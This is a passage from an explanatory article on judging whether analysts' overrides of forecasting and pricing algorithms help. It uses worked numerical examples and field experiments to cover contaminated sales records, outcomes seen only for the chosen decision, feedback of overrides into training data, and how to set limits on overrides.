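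Forecasters call this kind of comparison forecast value added. Goodwin, De Baets and their co-authors applied it to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while reductions, particularly large ones, typically helped.

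A firm that finds this pattern in its own data should check how it records sales before acting on it. Stock-outs make recorded demand too low, so reductions look better than they are. Double counting has the opposite effect.

### When the outcomes contain the same errors

Suppose the faulty till also supplies the sales figures used in the check. The table leaves out ordinary noise and compares the contaminated algorithm, which is always 5 units too high, with an analyst who is always right.

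| Record used for the check | Share of weeks | Algorithm's measured loss | Analyst's measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 25 | 0 |
| 50 units too high | 10% | 2,025 | 2,500 |
| Average | | 225 | 250 |

The true losses are 25 and 0, but the check favours the algorithm. To see why, write B for the recording error, which averages δ. For any decision d,

measured loss = average of (d − x* − B)² = (d − x* − δ)² + variance of B

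The algorithm recommends x* + δ, so its first term is zero and its measured loss is just the variance, 225. The analyst forecasts x*, so her measured loss is δ² plus the same variance. Her measured loss is higher than the algorithm's by δ², which is 25 here, although her true loss is lower by the same amount.

More data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With ordinary noise included, about 208 overrides would be enough to make a perfect analyst appear to do harm, at two standard errors.

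The same algebra works for overrides that correct only part of the error:

measured benefit = true benefit − 2δ × average reduction in the forecast

In the running example, the best cap the chain could set is 95, which lowers expected loss by 1.7 and the average forecast by 0.5. But its benefit as measured from the till data is 1.7 − 5, or −3.3, so a chain that relied on the till data would remove the cap.

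Counting how often each forecast is closer to the record is less sensitive to a few large recording errors. The analyst's number is still closer in 54% of weeks. But if half of the records are 10 units too high, it is closer in only 41%, even though δ is the same.

The check therefore needs audited outcomes, from receipts or another source that doesn't share the fault. Auditing a random sample of the overridden forecasts is enough. If an audit has already estimated δ, the chain can instead add 2δ times the average reduction back to the measured benefit, but δ must be the bias in the overridden cases. Suppose the forecasts for a fifth of the products are 25 units too high, and the analyst lowers only those, by 25 units each. Her measured benefit on them is −625. Adding back 2 × 25 × 25 gives the true benefit of 625. Using the average bias across all the chain's products, which is 5, would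 give −375.

### Outcomes seen only for the decision taken

You can score two forecasts against the same sales figure only if the forecast doesn't affect sales, and often it does. Suppose a store orders exactly the forecast amount, the algorithm recommends 65, and the analyst lowers it to 54. Customers want 60, so the store sells all 54 and runs out. Her squared error against recorded sales is 0 and the algorithm's is 121. But the algorithm was closer to what customers wanted, with a squared error of 25 to her 36.

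The chain sees the profit at the price it charged, but not the profit it would have made at the price it rejected. Studies of bail decisions also lack outcomes for the option that wasn't chosen.

The recommendation may also differ from what the algorithm would do alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2025) describes a study of hotels by Garcia and co-authors, in which managers could leave prices unchanged with almost no effort. The algorithm recommended exaggerated changes, which encouraged managers to update prices more often. Comparing the managers' prices with those recommendations would therefore mean comparing them with prices that a fully automated system might never charge. A log should also treat an unchanged price as a decision, because managers who had information the algorithm lacked still updated too rarely and lost revenue.

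A firm can test whether overrides help by carrying out a random subset of them. Suppose a chain's managers propose 500 price overrides, and the chain carries out 400 at random and uses the algorithm's price for the other 100. If weekly profit averages $212 per case in the first group and $200 in the second, an override adds about $12 a week. With a standard deviation of $60 per case, the standard error of that estimate is $6.70, so the chain would want more cases before relying on it.

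The chain should randomise whole stores if its products compete with each other. If a price cut on one yoghurt takes customers from the one beside it, comparing the two counts the second yoghurt's lost sales as a benefit of the price cut.

### The merchant experiment

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran an experiment of this kind with a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and recommended removing poor sellers. The retailer's merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*.

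In a 12-month trial of more than 30,000 products, the retailer carried out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. It could therefore see what a part earned where it was kept and what happened where it was removed, which it could not have learned from any single store.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered profit for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority, but raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market.

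Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute this to the merchants having other sources of information about new parts, for which the tool had no sales history. During a car's warranty period, dealers handle the repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early which parts are selling. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers constantly exchange this information.

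*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports that a pricing model usually earned more than the salesperson because it was more consistent, but human judgment worked better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

The merchant experiment is good evidence that overrides can help where people have information the algorithm lacks. It doesn't test what merchants do when the algorithm has plenty of records but some are wrong. Randomising wouldn't correct those records either. If the tills double-counted sales, the parts merchants kept would look more profitable than they were, while the parts they removed would have few sales left to double-count.

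In a later field experiment at a car-parts chain, merchants changed the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm instead of overruling its decision. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025). The gains were largest for products with high margins, little history or large suppliers. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage, according to the paper's appendix, so new products alone probably don't explain the average gain. Merchants may do better when they supply information and let the algorithm make the final calculation, but the two experiments also involved different decisions.

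The later experiment also measured forecast accuracy, and better accuracy did not necessarily mean higher profit. Suppose overrides cut the squared error from 36 to 4 on a product that earns 10 cents a unit and raise it from 4 to 16 on one that earns $20. Average squared error halves, from 20 to 10, but the overrides probably reduce the chain's profit.

### Why an analyst may never learn which is better

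Without an experiment, people judge an algorithm from their own experience. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically how this can fail even if every outcome people see is correct.

In their model, a doctor sees one patient after another and decides whether to do a biopsy. She has her own opinion and a machine's prediction, and she doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. After a biopsy, she learns whether the patient was ill and adjusts her trust in the machine based on whether its prediction was right. If she doesn't do a biopsy, she learns nothing, so her trust stays the same. She always does what seems best for the current patient, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

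Suppose one patient in five is ill and the doctor's own opinion is right 75% of the time. The machine is right either 90% or 60% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she wants a biopsy whenever the chance of illness is at least 20%, she should follow the machine when she thinks it is probably right 90% of the time, and her own opinion otherwise.

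The table shows what she sees, on average, for every 200 patients if the machine is in fact the better kind.

| Whose opinion decides | Biopsies | Machine was right | Machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| The doctor's | 70 | 63 | 7 |

The better machine is 1.5 times as likely to give a correct verdict (0.9/0.6), and the worse one is four times as likely to make a mistake (0.4/0.1). Her trust therefore falls unless she sees at least 3.4 correct verdicts for every mistake. While she follows the machine, she sees only 2.25, because she never learns about the 144 healthy patients it correctly cleared. Eventually she goes back to her own opinion. She then does biopsies on some patients the machine would have cleared, sees nine correct verdicts for every mistake, and starts to trust it again, and the cycle repeats forever.

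The opposite failure can occur when most cases call for action. If 160 of 200 patients are ill and the doctor follows the worse machine, she sees 96 correct verdicts and 16 mistakes, or six to one. Her trust grows, and she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a doctor who decides on her own opinion alone always learns the truth about the machine. A firm can use this result during a trial period by having analysts decide before they see the recommendation, which the system still records. The firm can also follow up a random sample of the cases in which nobody acted, if it can still find out the outcome.

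The doctor in the model doesn't allow for the cases she never sees. Someone who knew that most of the machine's visible mistakes are among its positive verdicts could correct for that, so real people may learn more than she does. But neither remedy works if the outcomes are contaminated.

ESMT Berlin, where both researchers teach, concludes that people can override algorithms frequently without inherently mistrusting machines. In that case, telling analysts to trust the algorithm more would be the wrong remedy, because they lack evidence.

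### Overrides in the next training set

An override can also contaminate the algorithm's next training data. In the stock-out example, the analyst ordered 54 units and customers wanted 60, so the store recorded only 54 sales. If one record in five is like this, p is 0.2 and b is −6, so the next forecasts will be 1.2 units too low.

Price overrides can bias an algorithm's estimates even if every sale is recorded correctly. Suppose a manager cuts prices whenever roadworks keep customers away. The records then show low prices alongside low sales, and an algorithm that has no data on the roadworks will underestimate how much a price cut raises sales.

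The risk is greatest when a firm trains the algorithm on past decisions instead of outcomes. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes this method, called judgmental bootstrapping. Its model was trained to predict the price a salesperson would set, using information the salesperson could see, such as the cost of materials and the size of the order. It did not use data on whether the customer accepted the price. This method captures a salesperson's knowledge and applies it consistently, but it would also build any systematic error in the salesperson's prices into the model.

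Repeated training can make such errors grow. Suppose a store manager overrides 30% of an algorithm's forecasts, adding 10 units each time. The algorithm starts without bias and learns from his numbers and the records for the other 70%.

| Records for the other 70% | Excess after one retraining | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sales | 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Recommendations that he accepted | 3 | 6 | Grows by 3 each time |

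The excess levels off when the training data includes correct sales, but if it includes accepted recommendations instead, the algorithm learns from its own earlier output and nothing corrects the excess.

Algorithms don't always reproduce human errors in full. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work by Hu and co-authors on small loans, where human evaluators favoured female applicants. Models trained on the evaluators' data reduced this bias even without a fairness adjustment, and removing the bias from the data could improve fairness further.

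Good records prevent most of these problems.

| What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the version of the model | Comparing the analyst with a later, retrained model |
| The change the analyst proposed, and why | Judging her only by what a limit allowed |
| The price or order that took effect | Linking sales to a price that nobody paid |
| The measured outcome, in a field of its own | Training on a forecast as if it were a sale |
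| Whether the product sold out | Treating 54 units sold as 54 units wanted |
| Whether the firm chose at random to carry out the override | Comparing cases that differed from the start |

The algorithm should learn from the measured outcomes and treat sales in a sold-out week as the minimum demand, so if a store sold out at 54 units, customers wanted at least 54. Deleting those weeks would make the forecasts too low, because stores sell out most often when demand is high.

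### When to change the limits

The number of overrides is weak evidence of whether the limits are right. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* offers a guideline based on de Véricourt and Gurkan's model that persistent overriding indicates a worse machine and prolonged uncertainty indicates a better one. But the car-parts merchants rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations, and the tool still did better overall.

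A more useful sign is the slope from the averaging condition, which measures how much of a proposed change is warranted. With audited outcomes, a chain can estimate it:

slope = average of (proposed change × (audited outcome − recommendation)) / average of (proposed change)²

The true slope is 0.28 for the analyst whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 8. With 100 audited overrides, the standard error is about 0.11. If the chain measured the slope against the faulty till's records instead, it would average zero, and the chain would wrongly conclude that her changes contain no useful information.

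| Sign in the audited cases | Response |
|---|---|
| Slope near zero or negative | Stop this kind of override, or require approval |
| Slope clearly positive but below one half | Tighten the maximum distance, since full changes raise the loss |
| Slope above 1 | Loosen the limit, since the changes are too small |
| Many changes stop at the limit and leave an error in the same direction | Loosen the limit |
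| Slope near 1 even for the largest proposals | Remove the limit for these cases |

The chain should calculate the slope from the changes the analyst proposed, including those that a limit reduced or an approver rejected. If she proposed lowering a forecast by 12 units and the limit allowed only 3, the final forecast can't show whether lowering it by the other 9 would have helped.

It should also calculate separate slopes for increases and reductions, and for new and established products. If increases do harm and reductions help, as in the forecasts that Goodwin and De Baets studied, a single limit will be too loose for increases and too tight for reductions.

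Many firms may need to start by restricting overrides. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, found that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments to statistical forecasts.

Caps and floors on the algorithm need their own review. The chain can check whether they are set at the right level by auditing the capped products. Once clean records have replaced the bad ones, it should remove any cap that corrected the double counting. An expiry date on each cap would force someone to check whether it is still needed.
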